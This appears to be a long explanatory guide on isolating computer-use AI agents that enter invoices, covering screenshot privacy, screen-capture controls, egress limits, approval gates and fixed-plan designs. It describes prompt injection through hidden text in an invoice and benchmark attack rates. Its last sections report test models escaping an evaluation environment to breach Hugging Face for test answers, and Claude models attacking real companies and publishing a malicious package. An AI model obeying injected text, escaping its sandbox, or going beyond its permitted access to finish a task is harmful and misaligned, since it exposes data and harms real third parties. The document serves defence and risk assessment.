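For now, an employer can probably achieve more by changing what the accounting program shows. Many programs let an administrator hide columns, close side panels or create a role that sees only the entry form. This keeps the data out of the screenshots, so no one has to detect it there. A developer can also crop screenshots to the form if the form stays in one place and error messages appear inside it. The agent will miss a warning about a duplicate invoice if it appears outside the cropped area.

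### Where the pictures go

On a Cloud PC, the images take a longer route than the clerk might expect. Microsoft provides screenshot capture as one of the tools that an agent's application calls over the network. The picture therefore goes from the Cloud PC to the application, and from there to the model. Copies can end up in several places:

1. **The agent's application.** If the employer bought the agent from another company, that company may run the application and receive every image. Microsoft names Login VSI, WorkspaceDNA, Eido and Runbook among the companies offering agents for these machines.
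2. **The model provider.** It receives every image that the application sends, including any earlier screenshots that the application sends again.
3. **The live view.** Anyone who can open the page with the live video can watch, including people who have no account in the accounting program.
4. **Recordings and logs.** Examples are AWS's session recordings and the audit screenshots from Windows 365 for Agents.

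If the agent takes five screenshots per invoice, handles all forty invoices in one conversation, and includes all the previous screenshots in every request, the application sends 20,100 images in total. If the developer starts a new conversation for each invoice, the application sends 600, which lowers the model bill. The model also can't confuse a supplier with one from an earlier invoice, because that invoice is no longer in the conversation.

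An accounting program may restrict who can see suppliers' bank details, but an IT administrator with no login for the program could still read them in a recorded screenshot of the agent's work. The company should therefore restrict access to recordings at least as tightly as access to the program itself, and delete the recordings once nobody needs them for an audit.

Isolation changes where the application takes the screenshots and what is on the screen at the time, but the application still sends them.

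### How long do the companies keep them?

There isn't one answer for each company, because the same model can come with different terms in a consumer app, a business subscription and a developer service. The standard terms in 2025 were as follows:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic.** Neither company trained its models on data from business customers' use of its developer interface by default. Both usually deleted the data within about 30 days, with exceptions for suspected misuse and legal obligations. Consumer accounts had different rules, and the companies could use those conversations for training unless the user had opted out.
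- **AWS.** Bedrock, its service for running AI models, did not store customers' prompts or the models' answers, use them to train AWS's models or pass them to the companies that developed the models.
- **Microsoft.** For OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft did not train on customers' data without permission. It could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

All four may have changed their terms since, so a company should use these only as a starting point for reading the current contract. These terms also cover only the model service, and the images go to other places too. With AWS's session recordings, for example, the customer decides how long to keep the files. It is unclear how long Microsoft keeps the audit screenshots from Windows 365 for Agents.

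An employer should get written answers on who holds each copy, how long they keep it, and whether anyone may use it for training. The promise "We don't train on your data" covers only the last point. A provider can still keep a picture of a supplier's bank details for a month, and an attacker who broke in during that month could steal it.

### Keeping the images in-house

The images stay inside the company if the model runs there too. The strictest option is to run the model on the same machine as the agent, so that no screenshot has to leave that machine.

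Cloud PCs can already run some models. In Microsoft Mechanics' demonstration, a developer uses the small model Phi-4-mini on a Cloud PC to generate an app, without sending anything to a cloud model. But Phi-4-mini works only with text, so it couldn't operate the accounting program from screenshots. The invoice agent would need a model that can interpret images and choose where to click.

A company can run GUI-Owl-7B, one of the agents in *PriMobiBench*, on its own hardware because the developers have released the model's weights, the learned values that make it up. The model is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, though it will probably make more mistakes than the best commercial models. A company could also run a larger downloadable model on servers in its own cloud account. The screenshots would then leave the agent's desktop but not reach an outside model provider.

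A managed service such as Bedrock is a compromise. The company uses it through its own cloud account, and under the 2025 terms the model's developer doesn't receive the images, but AWS processes them. That may be acceptable to an employer that already keeps its invoices on AWS. The employer should check who operates the model, because a cloud provider can also sell access to a model that runs on the model developer's own systems.

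Hosting the model internally affects only the copy of the screenshots sent to the model. Screenshots can still leave the organization if the agent's application sends logs to a supplier or someone turns on a recording.

### Putting the sensitive work behind glass

A company can also isolate the sensitive work instead of the agent. The agent works on the clerk's laptop, while the clerk handles payroll and customer files on a Cloud PC that blocks screen capture. The Cloud PC appears in a window on the laptop, and that window should be black in any screenshot the agent takes.

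This could suit an office where only a small part of the work is sensitive and the agent needs programs already on the laptop. The clerk can keep the payroll window open while the agent enters invoices next to it, and nobody has to build a new desktop for the agent.

Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* describes the older of its two controls for blocking screen capture. An administrator can block capture only on the employee's device, including screenshots and screen sharing, or also block tools and services inside the Cloud PC from capturing its screen.

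When the agent runs on the laptop, the setting for the employee's device is enough. If an administrator applied the stricter setting to every Cloud PC in the company, including those for agents, the agents might receive only black images, because they depend on capturing their own screens. Microsoft's instructions don't address this case, so it makes sense to test the policy on one agent machine first.

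The protection has several limits:

- It blocks capture through the standard features of the operating system. Microsoft says plainly that it doesn't provide the level of protection of digital rights management, the technology that film companies use against copying.
- On a Mac, some programs may not fully respect the block. Microsoft recommends Windows devices for highly sensitive content.
- An employee can still photograph the screen. Microsoft suggests adding a watermark with a code that lets administrators trace the session.
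- Employees can still share the remote desktop through supported versions of Teams. An agent that takes part in the meeting might see it there.
- Connections from an ordinary web browser don't work. The employee gets an error message and has to use Microsoft's app.

Phones and tablets need a separate Intune policy that blocks capture on the device. If that policy is missing, Windows 365 refuses the connection.

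Microsoft presents the feature as protection against capture, so an agent that controls the clerk's mouse might still click inside the payroll window even though it sees only a black image there. It would be safer to minimise the window while the agent works, or to limit the agent to particular programs if the product allows it.

The text in the window can also leave the Cloud PC by other routes, such as a clipboard shared with the laptop. The clerk might copy a salary figure in the payroll window, and the agent could then paste it on the laptop. Microsoft recommends turning off clipboard sharing and the connections to the laptop's drives and printers. According to *New Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs*, a repost of a Microsoft announcement, employees' new and rebuilt Cloud PCs now start with clipboard, drive, USB and printer connections disabled. Older machines may still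 have them on.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex* listed a preview that lets administrators allow or block these connections according to the user, the network and whether the device meets the company's security rules. An employer could, for example, allow the clipboard on a managed office PC but not on an employee's own laptop. If the agent is on the managed PC, the employer would have to block the clipboard there too.

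### What Display Protection adds

Microsoft has since introduced a control called Display Protection. Windows Forum's *Windows 365 November 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that Microsoft listed it as generally available in its November summary.

It is probably the feature that Microsoft previously called output protection. In August, Microsoft's *Windows 365 turns five* (2026) announced that output protection would be generally available in September and would shield a Cloud PC's screen from "screen scrapers and other endpoint threats". A screen scraper is a program that collects information from what a screen displays, which a computer-use agent also does as part of its work.

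According to Microsoft Mechanics, the Cloud PC's window turns black as soon as someone tries to take a screenshot from the device they are using to access it. The block also covers screen recorders from other companies, and the accompanying input protection guards against key loggers, which secretly record what a person types.

If Display Protection is the same feature, an agent on the clerk's laptop should get a black window whether it uses the normal Windows screenshot function or an outside recording program. It is unclear how much this adds to the older control, or whether it has the same gaps on Macs. The feature protects the screen from the device used to connect to the Cloud PC, so there is no reason to expect it to stop an agent inside the Cloud PC from taking screenshots.

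Microsoft says input protection requires the employee to have a physical Windows 11 device with a TPM 2.0 security chip, and local administrator rights to install the software. In many offices the clerk would need the IT department's help with the installation. Virtual machines don't qualify, so an agent's own Cloud PC couldn't use the feature to connect to another one.

In documentation for a preview, Citrix describes a similar control that applies more directly to AI. It detects and blocks attempts by Windows Recall to capture protected content on Copilot+ PCs with Arm processors. Recall regularly saves pictures of the screen so that the user can search them later. It isn't a computer-use agent, but the control shows that remote-desktop companies now try to stop software on the employee's own PC from capturing the remote screen.

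Before relying on any of these controls, a company should test them with the agent it plans to use. Microsoft tells administrators who apply its older policy to restart the Cloud PC, sign out and start a new session, because reconnecting to an existing session doesn't activate the protection. The clerk can then open a made-up payroll file in the protected window and ask the agent to describe the screen. If the agent can read out a salary, the protection isn't working.

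Even when the test succeeds, the agent is still on the clerk's laptop, where it can see personal email and any customer file that someone opens outside the protected window. The clerk has to remember to hide each thing the agent shouldn't see, which may be manageable for a few payroll files that are already on a Cloud PC. If the agent runs every day beside whatever the clerk has open, a separate desktop is safer, because the clerk then has to give the agent each thing it needs.

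## Does isolation stop a malicious page from making the agent leak data?

Isolation usually doesn't prevent this, because a leak can consist entirely of steps the agent is allowed to take. Suppose a dishonest supplier attempts an attack called prompt injection. Its invoice, one of the clerk's forty PDFs, includes a request in small grey print under the total to email the other invoices in the folder to an outside address. A clerk would ignore or report the request, but the agent receives it in the same screenshot as the supplier, date and amount, and may treat it as part of the job.

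The separate desktop doesn't stop this kind of leak. The agent has to open the invoices to do its work, and if it has a mailbox for corresponding with suppliers, it can also send email. It can therefore leak data without breaking any file permission or touching the clerk's laptop. Microsoft warns on its support page for the agent workspace that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or malware installation.

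The attacker doesn't need to know much about the company either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows them. Invoices with hidden instructions would work the same way.

### What the attacker can still get

If the agent works in the clerk's own session, the grey print could contain instructions to hand over the customer file or personal email, or to install a new program on the laptop. A freshly reset Cloud PC or clean hosted browser doesn't have the clerk's files or sign-ins, and any malware lands on a machine that the service will soon wipe.

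Everything the agent can access remains exposed, including the other thirty-nine invoices, any supplier records its login can open and whatever is in its mailbox. Giving its account less access reduces how much can leak, but the invoice agent needs access to invoices to work.

Websites inside the same workspace aren't necessarily safe from each other. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent can get around this rule by reading one page and typing what it read into another. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent expose data from other sites. A hosted browser with saved sign-ins for the accounting website and a mailbox could have the same problem.

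### Tests inside virtual machines

Researchers can safely test such attacks in a virtual machine connected to copies of real websites. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a Linux machine with copies of a file-sharing service, a forum and a workplace chat. It combined 9 ordinary tasks, such as installing a program from instructions found online, with 24 harmful goals. Four variations of each pair made 864 cases. The attacker could write only where any user can, for example in a forum comment or a shared file.

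In the main test, each run began with the malicious text already in front of the agent. The researchers ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. GPT-4o carried out 66% of the attacks, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43%, and OpenAI's Operator 7.6%.

An agent that deleted system files, stopped a service or filled the disk harmed only the virtual machine, which the researchers could restore from a saved copy. To leak data, the agent had to send a file from the machine through the chat, upload it to the file-sharing service or post it on the forum. The virtual machine didn't prevent this, since the agent needed those sites for its ordinary tasks.

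Few of the leaks succeeded in the main test, mostly because the agents weren't good enough at computer work. None succeeded through the forum or the file-sharing service, and at most a third did through the chat. GPT-4o tried to leak the file through the chat in every case and succeeded in 30%.

More capable agents were better at completing the attacks. Liao and colleagues later took 50 of the cases that had worked most often and had agents do the whole task from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attack in 38 of 46 runs (83%). Its successor, Opus 4.6, spotted the injection in 25 of 50 runs and carried out the attack in the other 25.

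*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested attacks that place visible instructions on a web page, using 306 cases on five platforms. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser agents. These figures and the 2025 results from *RedTeamCUA* are now out of date because developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks.

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, rebuilt the known types of attack by hand and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 attacks on multi-step web tasks worked, so the true success rate is probably below 2.6%. The same models were much worse at resisting attacks in coding tasks, where malicious instructions hidden in a skill (a file that teaches an agent how to do something) succeeded up to 100% of the time.

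Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers largely to attack text that a machine had optimised through trial and error. If that's right, a supplier who simply types a request into an invoice would probably fail against a current model, but an attacker with the time and skill to optimise the wording would have a better chance.

### Success rates in 2026

In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. When the attacker could try 200 times, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. By September, the rates for Anthropic's newer models were much lower, at least for work on a screen. The table shows Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1.

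| Type of work | Tries per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of tries, in 2 scenarios | The same |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of tries, in 10 scenarios | None |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, newest attacker | 200 | 56.87% of tries, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, in 36 scenarios |

The safeguards scan incoming content for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also block risky actions. The computer-use and coding tests are deliberately harsh. Their attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, which a real criminal normally can't do.

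The coding row matters even to an office that writes no code, because an agent that reads the PDFs by running a command is working partly like a coding agent. A good result for screen work may not apply to that part of its work.

When one of Anthropic's safety filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against these substitute models, as were all the successful attacks in the coding test. A company may therefore be relying on an older model's resistance to attacks without knowing it.

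Comparing providers is harder. The security company Gray Swan carried out a shared test with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and Anthropic published the results. Within 15 tries, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% of cases in graphical interfaces. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

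*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted 97.13% of injections in OpenAI's own test, so about one in 35 succeeded. This figure can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude, because the tests differ. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's published injection test for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors to other services, and that Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. An employer choosing a model to click through an accounting program might have had no relevant figure.

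Newer models have appeared since September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 in every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

Even a low success rate leaves a risk when an attack is easy to repeat. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same malicious invoice to 1,000 companies could expect about one success.

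A model that blocks every attack in one test may not do so in the next. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September's set of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven when Anthropic turned the safeguards off and in none when they were on. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of long office tasks, found attacks that worked on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells AI security services, but a company can hardly count on its model never being fooled.

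### Restricting where data can go

Egress control limits the network destinations a workspace may contact. The invoice agent could work with access to only four: the accounting website, the folder of invoices, the company's sign-in service and the application that runs the agent. If the malicious invoice contained instructions to upload data to an unknown website, egress control would block the connection even if the agent tried to follow them.

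The email in the example would still go out, because the agent writes it in the company's own mail service, which is on the list if the agent needs a mailbox. The mail service then delivers it to the attacker, and the workspace's rules don't apply to that delivery. In the *RedTeamCUA* tests, a list that permitted the chat, the forum and the file-sharing service for ordinary work would also have permitted the leaks. Any site that accepts messages, uploads or comments can carry data out, and so can the accounting program if it can email invoices.

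A company has to close these routes inside each service. It can leave the agent without a mailbox or give it one that can't send messages outside the company. It can also remove the agent's permission to share files or email invoices from the accounting program.

Reading a web page can leak data too. A web address can contain text, and the website receives that text as soon as the agent opens the page. Anthropic lists opening web addresses, filling in forms and downloading files among the ordinary browser actions that attackers can exploit. Copilot Studio's list of permitted websites doesn't prevent such leaks, since the agent can still open other sites.

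The products give administrators quite different controls:

| Product | What the company can restrict | What may still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | Folders, programs and connectors | Data sent to any website, since Microsoft's support page lists no control over destinations |
| MXC | Network access, through the developer's policy | Whatever the policy permits; enforcement can vary between isolation methods |
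| Copilot Studio | The websites and programs in which the agent may act | Text in the address of an unlisted site |
| Windows 365 for Agents | The sites a browser may open, through Intune policies for that browser | Data sent by a command instead of the browser, unless a firewall also blocks it |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | The sites the browser may open, through browser policies; network routes, through the company's private network or proxy | Traffic that doesn't go through the proxy |

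On a Cloud PC, an administrator can test the list of allowed websites by trying to reach an unlisted site from both the browser and the command line. If only the browser attempt fails, the company has restricted the browser but not the rest of the machine.

Strict lists also make some agents less useful. The invoice agent loses almost nothing because it visits the same few places every day. But a research agent has to read unfamiliar websites, so it can't work from a short list. It is also the agent most likely to come across a malicious page, so it makes sense to give it no access to company records.

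### Asking a person first

Another safeguard is to have a person approve sensitive steps. In the *RedTeamCUA* tests, Operator asked for confirmation before critical actions and paused when its detector flagged a possible injection. With both safeguards working, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.9% when a simulated user let everything through.

This evidence for approvals is weaker than it looks because the researchers assumed that the user would stop the attack whenever Operator paused. Also, in the 50 hardest cases, the detector stopped 30 attacks and the permission requests stopped only three. The requests might have stopped more if the detector hadn't acted first, but most of the measured protection came from software detecting the attack and alerting someone.

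Two other detectors did much worse. When Liao and colleagues tried them on the same 50 cases, the best version found only 30% of the injections. With a written warning in the agent's instructions, attacks still succeeded about 50% of the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unsupervised Operator.

People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. One of Microsoft's goals for agents in Windows is that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". If Windows applied that literally, a clerk would probably soon click "yes" without reading.

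A system can ask for review far less often. *LivePI* (2026) describes a policy gate, a program that checks each action an agent requests and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. When the researchers added one to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, none of their attacks succeeded. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 0.89% of the agent's actions for review and blocked 0.11%.

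However, the researchers wrote seven of the gate's rules for the sensitive items in their own test, such as cryptocurrency wallets, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the gate works. It's also much easier to write a rule for a named action like "send email" than for a mouse click, because a click at the same position could save an invoice or send one, depending on what is on the screen.

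*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a defence can lower the attack success rate simply by refusing a lot of legitimate work. It therefore recommends publishing the task success rate and the agent's permissions alongside the attack success rate.

The clerk's agent doesn't need to send invoices to anyone, so the company should block that action rather than ask a person to approve it. Approval suits actions that are occasionally legitimate, such as replying to a supplier. The person approving the email needs to see the recipient and the attachments, because "Allow the agent to send an email?" doesn't show whether anything is wrong. An end-of-day check works for payments that haven't gone out yet, but it's too late to recall an email containing bank details.

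### Fixing the plan in advance

If an agent has to decide on every step before it reads the invoice, text in the invoice can't add a malicious step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines this property, control-flow integrity, as keeping the agent to a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can influence which planned branches the agent follows, but it can't create new ones.

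The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers developed in 2025 for agents that use named tools. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that work from screenshots. For the forty invoices, it would go roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program: open the PDF, read the supplier, date and amount, find the fields, type the values and submit the form. The program includes branches for likely complications, such as a login page.
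2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs something from the screen, a second model looks at the screenshot and returns a value, such as an amount or the position of a button.
4. The software checks whether the screen matches what the plan expected, and chooses a branch accordingly.

When the second model reads the grey print, the request for the other invoices may even mislead it. But the model can only return values to a program that has no step for sending email.

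The protection covers the choice of steps but not the information used in them. The malicious text could still make the second model return the wrong amount, which the software would then type into the form. An attacker can also disguise one thing as another, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert looked like a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and ended up on the attacker's website.

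The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion. Both of their attacks could get past these checks, and stricter checks also flagged more harmless pages. A list of permitted destinations would help, since the attacker's website wouldn't be on it.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the original CaMeL also guards against leaks by labeling every value with its source and permitted readers. It checks those labels whenever the agent uses a tool. A rule could allow a supplier's bank details into the accounting program but not into an email to someone else. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out because a click alone doesn't show what it will do. The rules would be easier to apply if the accounting website offered agents an "add invoice" tool.

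Agents complete far fewer tasks when they have to follow fixed plans. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without this protection. With it, the agent completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The first-attempt figure is more relevant for invoices, because the benchmark resets after each attempt, while a failed attempt in a live accounting program might leave a half-finished entry behind.

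Most of the difficulty is in planning for screens that the planner can't see. An average plan contained about 41 actions or checks and 40 branches, and roughly half of it never ran. Results depended mainly on the planning model, and the study used models from 2025, so current ones should lose less performance. The protected agent also used about 1.9 times as many tokens, the units providers use to bill for text and images.

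Invoice entry suits this design better than most office work because every invoice follows nearly the same steps. An employee could check one plan and reuse it for the whole batch, which is much less tiring than approving hundreds of clicks. If the program shows an unexpected warning about a duplicate invoice, the agent should stop and leave that invoice for the clerk.

The planner doesn't need the screenshots, so a company could also keep them in-house by running the screen-reading model on its own hardware and sending an outside provider only the clerk's request. On 60 tasks, with five attempts at each, the protected agent completed 65% when a small downloadable model read the screen and 68% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

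## How well do the boundaries hold?

If a malicious invoice takes over the agent, the company has to rely on the boundaries around the agent's workspace. Their strength depends largely on what the agent and the clerk still share, because a flaw in a shared component can give one side access to the other.

| Where the agent runs | What it still shares | What a flaw in the shared part could expose |
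|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The clerk's session and the Windows kernel | The clerk's windows and files |
| Separate session | The kernel | The clerk's session and files |
| Local virtual machine | The hypervisor and the physical PC | The whole PC |
| Cloud PC or hosted micro-VM | The hypervisor and hardware in a data centre, perhaps with other customers | Other machines on the same hardware, but not the clerk's laptop |

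The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices for every program, so it has many functions that an attacker could try to misuse. A hypervisor does much less for its virtual machines, so an attacker has fewer places to look for a flaw.

It is less clear whether a separate session contains an agent better than a restricted process does. An agent that uses a desktop in its own session needs the part of Windows that draws windows and handles input. MXC can cut a restricted process off from that part completely, so, as Holmwood explains, the process can't attack it. A separate session still keeps the payroll message off the agent's screen, but a tightly restricted process may be harder to break out of.

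### What Microsoft intends to repair

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the separations it treats as security boundaries, including those between processes, user accounts, sessions and virtual machines. The list also includes AppContainer, the sandbox under MXC's process isolation. Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for serious reported flaws that break one of these boundaries. It may not fix other flaws until a later version of Windows. Microsoft rates a flaw that lets a virtual machine run code on its host server as Critical.

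The list dates from October 2024, before the agent workspace and MXC existed, so it includes neither. But both use boundaries that are on the list, so a flaw that let the agent into the clerk's session without permission should qualify for a fix.

It is less clear whether the criteria would cover MXC sharing too many folders by mistake. They apply to unauthorised access, and Windows treats the agent as authorised to open any folder that MXC has shared with it.

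Some familiar Windows protections are not security boundaries. Microsoft doesn't count the separation between administrators and the kernel as one, because an administrator can turn off Windows security features. An agent with administrator rights could turn them off too, which is a good reason never to give it those rights. Microsoft also doesn't promise to fix ways around AppLocker, which blocks unauthorised programs, or Controlled Folder Access, which protects chosen folders. A company that wants to limit which programs the agent can run would do better with Windows Defender Application Control, because Microsoft does intend to fix ways around it.

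A place on the list means that Microsoft plans to fix serious flaws when it learns of them. It doesn't show how many remain.

### Why Microsoft plans micro-VMs

Microsoft said in June that research shows AI models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, so it wanted a stronger boundary than process isolation that was almost as lightweight. A micro-VM puts a hypervisor between the agent and the PC, and its small disk image lets one computer run more micro-VMs than full virtual machines. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside.

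The invoice agent arguably does both, since it handles suppliers' bank details and may write and run a script after reading a stranger's PDF. But MXC's micro-VMs were still experimental in October, and Microsoft's June announcement doesn't mention a desktop inside them.

A hypervisor doesn't by itself block network access. In the June code that Holmwood quotes, MXC's Windows Sandbox method sets up its virtual machine with networking on. Unless another rule blocked it, a program inside could have sent data out without escaping the virtual machine.

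### Three ways to lose the invoices

Suppose the forty invoices reach a stranger even though the agent had its own Cloud PC. The isolation software may have had a flaw, which the supplier has to repair. Or the software may have worked, but somebody had left a setting wrong, such as a firewall rule that never took effect. The company could have found that mistake by testing the machine.

The invoices may also have left through a file server or mailbox that the agent was allowed to use. In that case, everything worked as intended, and no update would fix the problem.

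### Flaws in agent products

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of OpenAI's current cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the agent's remote computer for that session and impersonated the user on any website the user had signed in to. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

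Although the remote computer was temporary, the accounts were real. By contrast, Aurascape, a security company, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode that affected only the temporary virtual machine for one user's session and exposed no customer data. OpenAI patched that flaw too.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, a 2026 flaw in ChatGPT Workspace Agents could have led an employee who fell for a single phishing attempt to launch an invisible agent under the attacker's control. SecurityWeek says the security company Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June. A stronger virtual machine would have made little difference, because the attacker would have been giving the agent its instructions.

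AWS took much longer over a flaw in AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents and is a separate product from AgentCore Browser. AWS had advertised its "Sandbox" network mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that an attacker whose code ran inside could still send data out and receive commands. The response went like this:

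1. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025.
2. AWS released a fix on 1 November and had withdrawn it by 17 November.
3. In December, AWS decided to correct its description of the mode instead of fixing the flaw. It recommended a different network mode to customers who needed full control.
4. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the gap in April.

BeyondTrust praised the micro-VM itself, but the network rules around it were flawed. The possible damage depended on the permissions the customer had given the code. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the file storage and stored secrets in a customer's account, so a malicious invoice could have exposed data unrelated to invoices.

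By 31 July, AWS (2026) had also fixed a flaw in the AgentCore harness, the managed service that runs an agent and its tools. The flaw's impact was limited to the tools the customer had set up, and customers didn't have to do anything because AWS made the fix on its own servers. Another flaw was in the software library that developers use with AgentCore. AWS (2026) fixed it in version 1.18.1, which each customer has to install, and a company whose agent came from an outside developer may not know which version it has.

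### Who has tested the isolation?

The outside evidence is incomplete. CAISI tested a product that OpenAI has since replaced, so its results don't establish how secure the current cloud browser is. BeyondTrust's findings cover Code Interpreter and leave open whether AgentCore Browser had a similar gap.

Holmwood states that the study of MXC's code doesn't establish whether the isolation holds.

In its June announcement, Microsoft claimed that the Cloud PC in Windows 365 for Agents is fully separate from the user's machine, but it gave no test results. The support page for the agent workspace also describes the design without giving test results. A company that plans to put sensitive work on either should ask Microsoft for an outside test report and check that the testers tried to break out of the workspace as well as into it. The report should also be recent, because attackers now have much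 stronger AI models than they did a year ago.

### How test models got out at OpenAI

The most serious failures of 2026 happened in AI companies' own test environments. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The environment had no direct internet access, and its only opening was a program that fetched software packages for the models.

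OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the damage, citing OpenAI's technical report. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets.

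OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker and worked with it on a patch.

The program that failed was meant to secure a small, permitted opening. An agent's desktop at work has several such openings, including its connections to the model and the sign-in service, and perhaps a connector to the company's own servers. The company has to keep Windows, the hypervisor and the software behind each opening up to date.

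### The connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access.

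In fact the machines were online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and neither had noticed.

Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers all four, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

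- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so that it was available. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
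- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

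In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had been given false information. By September, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that it wasn't a simulation, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

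In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

However much the models were to blame, Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

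### What this means for an office

Unlike the agents in these tests, the clerk's agent has not been told to attack anything, and a commercial model normally comes with safeguards that were turned off for the tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

However, wrong settings are just as possible in an office. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent two weeks using AI models to look for them in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, and a company with fewer security specialists can expect to have some too.

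Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that an environment is sealed before every evaluation. For a pool of Cloud PCs, testing the network limits before the first job and after any change to the image or policy is probably enough. Wording alone doesn't block a connection, but Anthropic also advises writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If that claim is false, the model may draw the wrong conclusion about everything else it finds.

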